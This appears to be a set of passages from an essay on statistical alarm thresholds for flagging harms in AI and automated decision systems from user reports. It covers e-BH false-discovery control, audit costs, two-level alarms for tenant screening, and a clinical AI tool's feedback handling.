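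That date depends on the topic definitions. With definitions learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alarm about therapy, even when therapy was the only topic monitored. The researchers also chose therapy knowing that it had become important. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time, and probably no one would have seen a reason to act on it. The forum's users are also not representative of ChatGPT's users. Still, the project's website now updates daily, so future alarms will not rely on hindsight.

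A less strict correction for testing many groups, called e-BH, limits the expected *share* of flagged groups that are false alarms, instead of the chance of any false alarm. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, a single group still has to reach 5.67, but five groups can be flagged together if each reaches 4.06. According to *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026), the limit holds however the groups' results depend on one another, which is useful because groups such as women and women under 25 overlap. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) works out the conditions under which an analyst can stop at any time. The weaker guarantee seems fine for deciding where to look, but the stricter one is better if an alarm leads to a public accusation.

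### What an alarm should lead to

An audit is a sensible response to choose in advance because it doesn't presume that the software is at fault. Dai and colleagues likewise suggest, in their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, that an alarm might prompt further inquiry. The cost of chance alarms is modest. If an audit costs $20,000 and α is 0.1, a scheme that stops at its first alarm spends at most $2,000 per system, on average, on audits triggered by chance alone. Bias in who reports would add to that cost.

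The administrator could also set two alarm levels. An alarm at β = 1.2 might require the company to hand over its refusal rates for the group, so the administrator would no longer have to guess how much of the excess comes from reporting habits. An alarm at β = 1.75 might bring in an outside engineer to run paired tests on the software, changing only the surname.

An alarm doesn't settle any one person's case. If a system wrongly refuses 10% of applicants on average and 14% of a flagged group, it still treats 86% of that group correctly. The tenant with somebody else's record has to show that the conviction isn't hers, whether or not her group has been flagged. She also shouldn't lose her dispute because the test hasn't raised an alarm, since her group may be small or its members may rarely report.

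A scheme with few reports doesn't need a threshold, because staff can read them all. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a medical note-writing tool that received 107 comments from its users in about three months. The team linked each one to an investigation record. Some comments turned out to be misunderstandings, but others led to repairs. One repair, a new instruction to distinguish past medication orders from current ones, didn't have to wait for 58 more people to report the error.
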